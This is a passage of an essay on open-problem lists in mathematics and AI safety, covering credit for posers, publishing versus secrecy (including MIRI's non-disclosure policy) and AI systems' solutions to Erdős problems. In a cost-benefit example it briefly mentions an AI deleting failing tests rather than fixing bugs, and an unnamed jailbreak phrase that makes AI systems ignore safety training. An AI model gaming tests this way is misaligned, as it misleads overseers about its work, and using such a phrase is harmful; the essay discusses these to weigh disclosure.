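Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who said he was better at finding and expressing problems than at solving them, thought Wentworth had left out the list-writer's side. He argued that writing an open problem earned no status, and that people without status found it extremely hard to get any response, let alone persuade anyone to work on the problem. Well-known researchers, whom people would listen to, were usually busy with their own work. Newcomers either kept their ideas to themselves or published them and heard nothing.

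Shimi was describing his own experience, but Hilbert and Erdős fit the pattern, since both were already famous for solving problems. If Shimi is right, lists will contain too many problems from people with established reputations, and the field will neglect problems that those people miss.

The history of CSPLib supports part of his complaint. CSPLib is a library of constraint problems, in which the solver must find values that satisfy several rules at once, as in drawing up a timetable. It holds both open and solved problems, mostly for testing algorithms. Ian Gent and Toby Walsh launched it in 1999, and hundreds of researchers have used it since. In *CSPLib*, Gent and Walsh (2019) reported that few users contributed problems and that the last new one had arrived about a year earlier. They thought the same was probably true of almost every benchmark library, and blamed it partly on the lack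 of credit for submitting a problem.

Gent and Walsh got credit for the library. The conference where they presented it cut their paper to two pages and a poster, but twenty years later the paper had more than 300 citations and was among the three most cited that either of them had written. Users cited the library as a whole, so most of the credit went to its founders, and someone who contributed a single problem got very little.

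The library's later editors tried to correct this by adding a ready-made citation to each problem page, naming the person who proposed it. Gent and Walsh used one to cite problem 133, the knapsack problem of choosing what to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. They said only that the incentive might help, and the year without a submission suggests that it was not enough. The library's supporters also held hackathons at conferences to write new entries. The editorship has changed hands twice, partly because new editors may have more enthusiasm and better contacts among younger researchers.

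Other groups have made writing problems part of work that already earns credit. Participants in an AIM workshop draft problems during the meeting, so they don't have to set aside separate time for it. Hamieh, Kadiri and colleagues published their workshop's problems as a paper, which counts as an ordinary publication for each of them. Naming a problem after the person who posed it needs no funding and can keep that person's name in use for a century if other people take up the problem.

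Prizes can also reward work that improves a problem without solving it. ARC's contest rules allowed entrants to win money for finding a new counterexample or clarifying the question. Few list-writers have ARC's budget, but a funder that already offers prizes for solutions could set aside a tenth of the money for people who improve the listed problems.

One reader of Wentworth's post suggested letting users vote on how important each problem is, or rank problems on their profiles. This could draw attention to a good problem from an unknown author. But people can only vote for problems they understand, so the votes would probably favour the easily explained problems that already bring solvers the most prestige.

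## Publishing problems compared with keeping research private

A researcher with a good problem can publish it on a list or keep it private. Publishing may bring in unexpected solvers through broadcast search. It also lets other people reuse partial results and catch mistakes early, as they did with problem 333. Keeping the problem private protects the credit for solving it and saves the time of explaining its context. It can also keep dangerous knowledge away from people who might misuse it.

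Most researchers publish some things and keep others private. A group can publish a question and hold back partial results on it, or publish results without the questions and ways of thinking that led to them.

### Thurston's two fields

The mathematician William Thurston tried both approaches. His first subject was foliations, ways of filling a space with layers, roughly as pages fill a book. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalled proving a series of dramatic theorems fairly quickly and publishing the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was cleaning it out, and graduate students stopped studying it.

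Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which assumed background that few readers shared, so newcomers found the key proofs hard to learn. He had supposed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to earn credit for theorems.

According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston called for further work in the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field, and recommended his predecessors' geometrical methods over his own. People left anyway. A general invitation offers much less than a problem list, but a list might not have kept them either, since someone who expects Thurston to solve every problem first has little reason to start on one.

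Thurston later worked on three-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space close up but can have a complicated overall shape. He conjectured that all of them can be cut into pieces with standard geometries (the geometrization conjecture) and proved this for a large class. This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers ran seminars on the notes, and many told him they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

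Explaining the background to William Thurston's geometrization theorem was slow even in person. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. He was also slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove, which left other people room to earn credit. Some of them found different proofs of the geometrization theorem, and the field thrived.

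In 1982 Thurston published 24 questions about three-manifolds and related subjects, beginning with the geometrization conjecture. Perelman proved that conjecture in 2003, and mathematicians have resolved 22 of the 24. Three of the 22 called for software rather than proofs, and programs such as SnapPea largely met that need. Mathematicians resolved 17 of the other 19 in 2000 or later, at least 18 years after Thurston posed them. Ian Agol settled four of those 17 in 2012 and 2013, in one case by building on Daniel Wise's work. The two open questions concern the volumes of certain three-manifolds and the shape of spaces built from arithmetic groups.

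Few problem lists have been as successful as Thurston's, but many of its readers had already learned the background from his notes and lectures, so it is impossible to say how much the list added. His delay in publishing proofs may have done little harm, at least for the main conjecture. He had predicted that a general proof would probably not extend his own, and Perelman used a different method.

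Thurston compared only two fields, and he was judging his own conduct. He was also well known by the time he worked on three-manifolds, and he said he felt no strong need to compete for more credit. A doctoral student who holds back a proof so that others can find one may not get a job.

### Sharing progress during a contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, more directly tested the effect of sharing. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, for a two-week contest on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Entrants had to write a program that compared and labelled genetic sequences quickly and accurately. A computer scored each submission, and entrants could submit as often as they liked.

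Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the entrants into three groups. In one, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, every submission became visible to the whole group immediately. The third group switched from the first rule to the second after a week. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money, but in the group that shared throughout, half of it went to people whose earlier code the top entrants said they had used.

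| | Code shared at the end | Code shared throughout |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 |
| People who submitted code | 46 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours worked, by their own account | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different combinations of techniques | 27 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 94 |
| Best score | 71 | 100 |

When people shared their code throughout, fewer took part, and each made about three submissions instead of seven. But the best results were much better, and the work took roughly half the total hours. Of the 33 people who submitted code, 30 looked at other people's, opening an average of 34 earlier solutions each. As a group, they also tried fewer approaches, because they tended to improve what already worked.

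The difference in scores is uncertain because there was only one group under each rule. A single exceptional programmer could account for much of the gap in the best score. Everyone else in the sharing group could then copy that programmer's code, which would raise the 90th percentile too. Boudreau and Lakhani cautioned that the better results under sharing might not apply elsewhere. They put more weight on the trade-off that sharing makes reuse easier but reduces effort and variety.

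Everyone in the experiment knew the problem from the start, so the results are evidence about whether a list should show work in progress, but not much evidence about whether to publish the problem at all. Innovation Growth Lab concluded that early sharing probably suits problems that already have an effective solution, while sharing only at the end may be better when nobody has one, because people then test a wider variety of ideas. Sharing was also unusually easy in the experiment, since an entrant could read a rival's program with one click, while Thurston's readers needed three weeks for a section of his notes.

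### When holding back a partial result pays

The programmers had to follow their group's rule, but researchers can usually choose when to reveal a result. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) models this choice in a project where researchers can start some steps only after learning the solutions to earlier ones. Each step has its own reward, and the priority rule decides who gets it. Someone who solves a step can publish at once, or keep the solution private and start on the next step before others can.

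Their simplest example has two equally able researchers and two steps, the second of which takes twice as long on average. Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards for the steps, and suppose one researcher has just solved the first. If she publishes it, she collects R₁ and both researchers start the second step together, so she expects

R₁ + R₂/2

If she keeps quiet, she is trying to finish the second step before her rival finishes the first. She has a one-in-three chance of doing so, because the first step is twice as quick, and would then collect both rewards. Otherwise her rival publishes the first step and takes R₁, and each again has an even chance of R₂. (The model assumes that time already spent on a step doesn't bring its solution any closer.) She therefore expects

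(R₁ + R₂)/3 + (2/3)(R₂/2) = R₁/3 + 2R₂/3

A researcher does better by publishing if 4R₁ > R₂. If R₁ is 10 and R₂ is 100, she expects 60 from publishing and 70 from keeping quiet. If R₁ rises to 50, in proportion to the difficulty of the first step, she expects 100 from publishing and only about 83 from keeping quiet. The same condition holds if her rival is also willing to hold results back.

Banerjee and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If researchers' abilities differ only in overall speed, rewarding each step in proportion to its difficulty makes immediate publication stable, meaning that nobody gains by holding back while the others publish. This works however the steps depend on one another, as long as no dependencies are circular. If the whole reward is for the last step, everyone holds back and has to solve every step alone. A long project can then take longer by a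 factor proportional to the number of researchers.

A prize for a complete solution, such as Clay's, comes close to that extreme, although mathematicians can also earn credit by publishing partial results. Someone who writes a problem list and wants people to share progress could therefore divide a large problem into steps and name whoever solves each one.

Setting rewards for steps is easier when someone already knows the steps. Nobody can set a reward for a lemma that no one has thought of, and the rewards must also reflect how hard the steps seem. Publishing takes no time in the model, so a researcher who must spend a month explaining a partial result would need a larger reward than these formulas give. In the model, everyone also ends up working on the same step at once. That does no harm if two people solve a step twice as fast as one, but in Kitcher's model each extra person adds less.

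### Working wholly in public

In the Polymath project, mathematicians publish every step as they go. Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite readers to solve an open problem together. Seven weeks later this first problem was "probably solved", and papers followed under a shared pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath.

A shared pseudonym avoids arguments about who contributed most, but it does little to help someone applying for a job. The project's wiki later began to record individual contributions and grant acknowledgements. Banerjee and colleagues saw Polymath's practice of combining many small contributions as support for dividing a project into small steps. They also noted that such platforms were still small and that participants often received no formal credit.

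Polymath is good evidence that mathematicians can solve a hard problem without keeping any of their work private. It is weaker evidence that most would want to, because the participants volunteered knowing how the project worked. Gowers was also already well known, which makes it far easier to get a response, as Shimi argued.

### The Manhattan Project objection

Mathematicians who keep research private do so mainly to secure credit for it. In AI safety, some researchers also worried that publishing a problem could help someone build a dangerous system.

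In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser called for a list of open problems in "Friendly AI", then the common term for AI that would reliably act in humanity's interests. He joined the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, as an intern that year. He thought even people who could help often had no clear picture of what was unsolved. He wanted someone to define each problem, explain how it related to the others, point to existing research and suggest what to try next. His models included Hilbert's problems, the Clay prizes and Polymath.

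One commenter asked whether Muehlhauser meant to list all the questions whose answers would let someone build a Friendly AI. The commenter pointed out that the Manhattan Project would never have published the equivalent list for a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he hoped to publish only problem definitions that reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The commenter had recently begun to think that harmless-looking advances might be dangerous, and asked whether the institute had changed its strategy. Muehlhauser said he wasn't aware of any change and had no fuller answer yet.

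The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a fair warning about some lists, because an expert who publishes a question also reveals that it is worth answering, which can save a rival years of work on the wrong questions. But the project's physicists had a fairly good idea of what a bomb would require, while nobody in 2011 had a comparable plan for advanced AI. Another participant in these debates compared demands for proof of safety to telling Dmitri Ivanovsky, a pioneer of virus research, to stop in 1892 until he knew the work was safe. A third thought that an open project would probably develop the theory faster, but that openness looked like a bad idea once somebody might be close to building the system.

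Muehlhauser (2012), in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, wrote that much of the technical agenda should stay secret for the same reasons as the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus, but that researchers could safely discuss some of it in public. His examples of safe topics included economic models of AI systems that improve themselves, and ways of working out what people value from realistic models of how they make decisions. He estimated that the proposed document would require two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other people's work.

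The proposal gave no test for telling safe problems from dangerous ones. This is difficult for the list-writer and also for readers, who cannot tell whether an omitted problem is dangerous, unimportant or forgotten. One reader was uncomfortable with the self-censorship and later asked whether MIRI could demonstrate a change of policy by releasing material it had held back.

MIRI later published a technical agenda covering six topics on which it thought people could already make progress, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*.

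### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

In November 2018, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer.

Soares gave several reasons for keeping MIRI's research private. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, and he thought its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose experiments explored electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. Soares also thought that explaining unfinished ideas to a wide audience would take time away from research.

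Soares also thought that safety work might make AI systems more capable, and that it was hard to predict when it would. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower limits that exposes rounding errors. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI would want to publish such insights widely. Other insights might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since MIRI might need years to find out which kind it had, he favoured long delays before publishing.

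His most unusual reason was that the researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose possible dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This evidence is weak because it comes from their own impressions, but a commenter on the policy described a similar problem in biosecurity, where researchers avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats in case this gives someone ideas.

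Soares expected keeping research private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful feedback and raise money, and keeping secrets would take effort. Other researchers would also be unable to build on its work as it appeared, but this did not worry him much because few people outside MIRI seemed to benefit from its papers.

Some readers disagreed with MIRI's policy of keeping research private. Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post linking to the announcement, drew a comment from someone planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world. The commenter understood the reasons for the policy but wrote that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating insights MIRI already had. Another commenter pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers and needed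 material to learn from. The dedicated ones would read even rough notes, once MIRI was confident that the notes were safe.

A writer comparing charities for donors pointed out that when an organisation publishes nothing, donors cannot tell whether it has dangerous results or nothing worth publishing. A MIRI supporter replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work closely even when it was public. That may well be true, but a donor could at least have paid an expert to read the published papers.

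Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought MIRI's policy of keeping research private would be useful partly because others could learn from its consequences. Some evidence of those consequences came two years later, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the standard way of training neural networks. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling back the research directions described in 2018 because they had produced less concrete progress than expected.

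Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because of MIRI's mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not say whether secrecy had helped or hurt, and most of the institute's other work was still private by default. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have had nothing useful to say about such unfamiliar work, and it is impossible to tell which from one case with no comparison.

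The predicted loss of funding seems to have been modest, at least in 2020. MIRI received about $6.4 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and held no formal fundraiser, partly because this support was already strong. Soares had not listed the risk that outsiders may repeat MIRI's failure because they know roughly what it attempted but not the details of what went wrong.

### A rule for a single entry

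MIRI's default applied to nearly everything, which saved its researchers from judging each idea as they had it. A list-writer considering a single entry can make a more precise decision. Publishing is worthwhile if

V > T + C + H

Here V is the expected value of the work outsiders would do because of the entry, T is the time needed to explain it, C is the credit the list-writer expects to lose, and H is the expected harm. V and H include only what would not have happened anyway, so both are low for a question that others are about to publish. Lost credit differs from T and H because whoever solves the problem gains it. It belongs in the rule because the list-writer decides whether to publish, and a funder who wants more entries can compensate the list-writer for it.

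Two invented entries can serve as an example, with everything measured in hours of the list-writer's work. The first is the problem of detecting when an AI system has deleted a failing test from a program instead of fixing the bug. The second describes a phrase that makes several AI systems ignore their safety training, and the problem is to explain why it works. No company has yet blocked the phrase.

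| | Deleted tests | Unblocked phrase |
|---|---|---|
| V: value of outside work | 10% chance of 2,000 = 200 | 30% chance of 2,000 = 600 |
| T: explanation | 40 | 10 |
| C: lost credit | 30 | 20 |
| H: expected harm | 1% chance of 1,000 = 10 | 20% chance of 10,000 = 2,000 |
| V − T − C − H | +120 | −1,430 |

The list-writer should publish the first entry and keep the second private, even though the second takes less time to explain and outsiders are more likely to solve it. The decision depends on the harm estimate, which is the least certain number in the table. With the other figures unchanged, the second entry would be worth publishing only if the chance of serious harm were below 5.7 per cent (570/10,000).

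The list-writer could also show the second entry only to researchers at the companies affected. If this kept a third of the value of outside work and cut the chance of harm to 1 per cent, with the other drawbacks unchanged, the balance would be +70. The list-writer could still publish the question later, whereas nobody can withdraw a phrase that thousands of people have copied. Once the companies have blocked the phrase, the list-writer can estimate the harm again and may be able to publish the question.

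## What happened to problem lists in mathematics

Mathematicians usually agree whether someone has solved a problem, so their lists have clearer outcomes than lists in most fields. It is harder to know what they would have worked on without the lists. Most of the evidence on this comes from people who used the lists and valued them.

### Kirby's three lists

Rob Kirby, who started the best-known problem lists in low-dimensional topology, owed part of his early career to a list by John Milnor. (Topologists study the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, and "low-dimensional" means up to four dimensions.) As a graduate student in 1963, Kirby heard Milnor present seven open problems at a conference in Seattle. One was the annulus conjecture, which says that the region between two nested spheres is always shaped like a thick shell. Kirby proved it in 1969 for dimensions five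 and higher, with some restrictions. Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* reports that his university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary. Kirby said that Milnor's list had given him a wider choice of projects than the people around him would have.

Kirby began collecting problems in August 1976, by telephone, by letter and at conferences. He published about 80 of them in 1978, in chapters on knots, surfaces, three-dimensional spaces, four-dimensional spaces and miscellaneous questions. The field moved so fast that the list was nearly out of date within a few years. He began a second list in 1993, when he could collect problems by email, and published it as a book of 415 problems in 1997.

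İnanç Baykur and Daniel Ruberman began collecting problems for a third list, called K3, around 2013. Ten years later, they and Kirby brought a few dozen topologists to the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) for a week. At most AIM workshops, participants draft a problem list on the first afternoon and spend the other afternoons working on some of the problems in groups of four to six. The K3 group spent the whole week on the list. Their shared document was nearly empty on Thursday morning and had more than 250 pages by Friday. According to AIM, the finished book has close to 400 problems, which include nearly a thousand smaller questions and conjectures. The publisher's page for *K3* (Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman, 2026) gave June 2026 as the expected publication date.

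The organisers wrote that the first two lists had stimulated and guided research in the field. John Baldwin, a topologist and one of the K3 editors, said that anyone writing a recommendation for a mathematician who had solved a Kirby problem would mention the solution. Another topologist, Arunima Ray, said her doctoral adviser gave her the second list in 2011, soon after she passed her qualifying exams, to show her which big problems interested people.

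These accounts are good evidence that young topologists read the lists and that solving an entry helped their careers. They don't show what Baldwin's candidates or Ray would have worked on otherwise, which nobody seems to have measured. The organisers of a third list also naturally think well of the first two.

The history of the field also gives some reason to doubt that the lists held its attention as firmly as the organisers suggest. Michael Freedman's 1981 proof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was among the advances that made the first list look dated, but the conjecture was famous long before Kirby compiled that list. By 2023 most of the problems on the first two lists were still unsolved, and many had gone out of fashion.

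The number of problems still unsolved is less worrying, because the editors wanted hard ones. Maggie Miller, another K3 editor, said that a solution should have the potential to change the field, and Baykur expected perhaps a small percentage to be solved within two or three years. The editors could learn more about the list's influence if they kept a record of the problems they considered but left out. In ten years, someone could compare the work on those problems with the work on similar ones in the book.

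The editors were still debating how often to update K3. Keeping an online version current would make it useful for longer, but Baykur valued the old lists as records of how topologists saw their subject in the 1970s and 1990s. A list-writer can serve both purposes by leaving the published text unchanged and recording new solutions separately. Nobody has recorded the solutions for most workshop lists, so there is no count of how many of their problems have been solved.

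### Sixty years of the Kourovka Notebook

Group theorists, who study symmetry abstractly, have kept one list going since 1965. Mikhail Kargapolov proposed it that February at a symposium in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years. The 21st issue, published in 2026 as Khukhro and Mazurov's *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, adds 150 problems. More than 500 people have contributed problems.

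The editors report that mathematicians have solved more than three-quarters of the problems in the notebook's first two issues, and call this perhaps the most striking illustration of its success. Solving 75 per cent over 60 years works out to about 2.3 per cent of the remaining problems each year (1 − 0.25^(1/60)), if the rate was steady. At that rate, someone who judged the list after ten years would have found only about a fifth of it solved.

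The figure covers only the two oldest issues, and nobody has a comparable figure for group theory questions outside the notebook. But it shows that a list can stay in use for decades if somebody keeps editing it. A larger share of Thurston's questions has been resolved, 22 of 24 in about 40 years, but they came from one exceptional mathematician in a field he had largely shaped.

The wording of an entry may also affect whether anyone can finish it. Of the 20 problems from 1965 that the notebook still lists as unsolved, ten require a description, a classification or a set of conditions. One is to find conditions that ensure a group of matrices can be ordered. A solver could make progress on that for years without everyone agreeing that the problem is closed.

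The 2026 issue has a new symbol for problems where an AI system has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed. The editors tell readers to treat these problems as unsolved and invite them to confirm the solution or find a mistake. One contributor, Achyuth Jayadevan, has posted AI solutions to at least five problems from the early issues, and specialists have so far confirmed two of the solutions.

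Problem 3.46, which had been in the notebook since 1969, also has a confirmed solution. The question is whether a group can have more than one, but only finitely many, of a certain kind of largest subgroup, and the answer is yes. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) presents this and seven other solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and describes what AI contributed to them. Wouter van Doorn, the first author, became known through the Erdős problems website.

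### The Erdős problems site, 2023 to 2026

Thomas Bloom launched a website of Paul Erdős's problems in early 2023, starting with a couple of hundred. He made it mainly for his own use, because he had trouble telling the solved problems from the forgotten ones. When Erdős had stated a question vaguely, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. He hoped mathematicians could use modern techniques to solve many of the obscure problems, leaving a core of difficult and interesting ones.

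Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", an average of between five and six a month. Sawhney and Sellke recorded the site's totals in October 2025, and *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) recorded them at the end of January. Quanta Magazine gave totals for August 2026, and *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) uses a snapshot of the database from 17 October.

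| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | 38% |
| End of January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | 41% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | 46% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | 47% |

The number of solved problems rose by about 21 a month over the first three months, then by about 12 a month until the end of August, and by about seven a month after that. All three rates are higher than the earlier average, but they aren't strictly comparable with it because Bloom added 116 problems between the first and last rows, and some of them may have been solved before he listed them.

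The October count is probably also too low. OpenAI published more than 700 proofs that month, and the maintainers need time to review such claims before changing a problem's status. The snapshot already included five problems that had a solution in Lean but still counted as unresolved.

### New proofs and old ones

The number of Erdős problems marked solved rose fastest when people began using AI to search for forgotten solutions. Sawhney and Sellke began searching in October 2025, after Sawhney noticed that problem 339 seemed too easy to be open. Early in 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems marked solved since October, mostly through such searches. In at least two cases, an AI model had found an original proof with little human help.

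Terence Tao started a wiki that tracks AI contributions to the problems in more detail. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises its records by how much people did and whether similar work already existed:

- In about 60 cases, AI worked with little human involvement and nobody identified comparable earlier work.
- In about 25 cases, AI worked with little human involvement but somebody later found comparable work.
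- In just under 40 cases, AI worked with little human involvement from literature that people already knew about.
- In more than 115 cases, people contributed significantly alongside AI.

Comparable literature existed for about half of the contributions that AI systems made with little human help. The true share may be higher, because a search for earlier work can miss some of it.

The effect of AI is even harder to separate from that of the comment threads, which Bloom had added only two months before Sawhney's search. Van Doorn made his progress on problem 1102 without AI, and said the collaboration that followed would have been impossible without the site and its comments. The threads therefore helped produce some progress without AI, but a few cases like this aren't enough to show how much.

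Solutions often combined AI output with work by people in the problem threads. An AI solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that van Doorn had already posted in the problem's thread. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes a similar combination. Kevin Barreto announced an AI proof in that problem's thread, so he didn't have to find people to search for earlier solutions and simplify the proof. A regular visitor who had often found earlier solutions to supposedly new results searched for one and found none. Boris Alexeev then ran the AI system Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it.

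The Kourovka Notebook, whose editors collect solutions mainly by correspondence, offers a rough comparison with Bloom's Erdős site, which has an active comment forum. *OpenFrontiers* includes 16 problems from the notebook in its collection of problems solved in 2026, so a list can attract many solutions in a short time without such a forum. But some of those solvers, including van Doorn, had met collaborators through the Erdős site.

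### How many problems AI systems tried

We can learn little about a system's abilities from an announced solution unless we also know how many problems it failed to solve. Google DeepMind published such figures after its research system, Aletheia, attempted all 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős site in December 2025. A checking step picked out 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a different question from the one Erdős intended.

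This left 13 useful results. In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues classed five as new, of which two were complete solutions and three each answered one part of a problem. The other eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had apparently rediscovered three of these independently and had found the published solutions to the other five.

Quanta Magazine instead counts four new solutions and nine old ones, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for putting proofs into Lean, also gives four as the number that DeepMind solved autonomously. Most likely, someone found an earlier solution to one of the five. Feng and colleagues had earlier counted nine supposedly new solutions, but dropped several as they and outside experts searched the literature.

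*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include literature searches as well as proofs, and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The two complete solutions are about 0.3 per cent of the problems attempted. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five new results deserved a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

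A separate DeepMind team had its system write proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available and resolved nine. Some statements are parts or variants of the same problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine belong to seven problems and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of them. A fifth, problem 741, counts as solved on the website, although one reading of it remains open.

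The team put the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each resolved statement. The failed attempts may well have cost more than the successful ones, because the system kept working on them until it reached a limit.

Bloom then helped to set a harder test. From the 652 open problems on his site, he chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal. He and Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the resulting list of 68 entries. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each got one attempt at every entry, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

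With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. The successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved.

| Attempt | Entries tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind sweep, December 2025 | 700 open problems | Two new full solutions, three new partial ones, eight old ones |
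| DeepMind formal search, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | Nine resolved, from seven problems |
| Epoch AI's test of Astra, September 2026 | 68 selected entries | Two solved |
| Epoch AI's further attempts | The same 68 | Five solved in all, counting the first two |

These rows don't form a trend, because the problems became harder as the systems improved. Epoch AI's test also required a Lean proof, which can take far more work than the argument itself.

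The best-known AI result on an Erdős problem concerns the unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. The original proof took 18 pages, but the version written in the proof assistant Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

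The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians soon improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture. The original result was clearly valuable, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because AI companies have disclosed little about how many other problems they tried.

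The same gap affects OpenAI's October release, which included solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems at once. By 29 October, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68, whether by people or AI. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Because he chose the 68 before anyone had solved them, the count of 17 is a fair measure of how quickly people and AI systems solved a set of difficult problems, but not of how often OpenAI's model succeeds.

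*OpenFrontiers* covers 110 problems, from many lists besides Erdős's, that were open at the start of 2026 and had a solution by the end of September. The published solutions credit AI with the key mathematics in 55 cases and mention AI assistance in another 36. The remaining 19 disclose no AI use, though their authors may still have used it. AI's contribution rose during the year, with 41 of the 55 solutions dating from July or later. But the compilers drew partly on public releases of AI proofs, so 55 out of 110 is probably too high a share for mathematics as a whole.

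### Hobbyists, reviewers and experts

Bloom was surprised that, until the unit distance result, most of the new AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the companies' own researchers. Barreto was a student at Cambridge, and Liam Price had left university without a degree. Price says he can't check the proofs he gets from AI models, but Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. In May 2026 both were co-authors with Tao and others on a paper about problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another.

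Van Doorn used to work on mathematics alone. He said Bloom's site had changed his life, and that people now write to ask him to think about a problem with them. He credits AI with most of the ideas in many of his recent papers, and sees his contribution as making the proofs simpler, more general and easier to read. This is useful because other mathematicians can build more easily on a proof they understand.

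The site also attracts people who don't do this work. Bloom described papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI model had written the proof, checked it and written the text, and which no human had read or ever would. In DeepMind's sweep, a program discarded most of the original 700 answers, and mathematicians still had to grade 200 to find 13 useful ones. A volunteer who runs a website has no such team to check papers that even their senders haven't read.

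Some experts lost interest. Noga Alon stopped trying to solve Erdős problems, and Tao has stepped away from the site's community to do his own work. Their departure hurts the list, but mathematics may not suffer if both now spend the time on better questions.

### Whether AI systems worked on the right problems

Much of the early effort went to convenient problems. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, explained that Erdős's questions were scattered over more than a thousand papers until Bloom collected them, and that AI companies then saw they could use the collection as a benchmark. Most of the questions are also in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well.

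Tsoukalas and colleagues narrowed the choice further by trying only problems that volunteers had already formalised in Lean, whatever their importance. The system they used also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or about 9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the Erdős statements. A company that wanted many solutions would therefore do better with the sequence conjectures, although they may matter less to mathematicians.

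The problems that people solve with AI also often come from published lists. About a dozen of the claims collected in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) concern Erdős's questions, and so do 40 of the 110 problems in *OpenFrontiers*. Both collections probably exaggerate the influence of lists, because a solution to a listed problem is easier to find and count.

Several mathematicians doubted that the early solutions mattered much. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone, so solving one may not affect anything else. Carlo Pagano, who worked on the DeepMind sweep, wanted to see AI tested on problems of broader interest.

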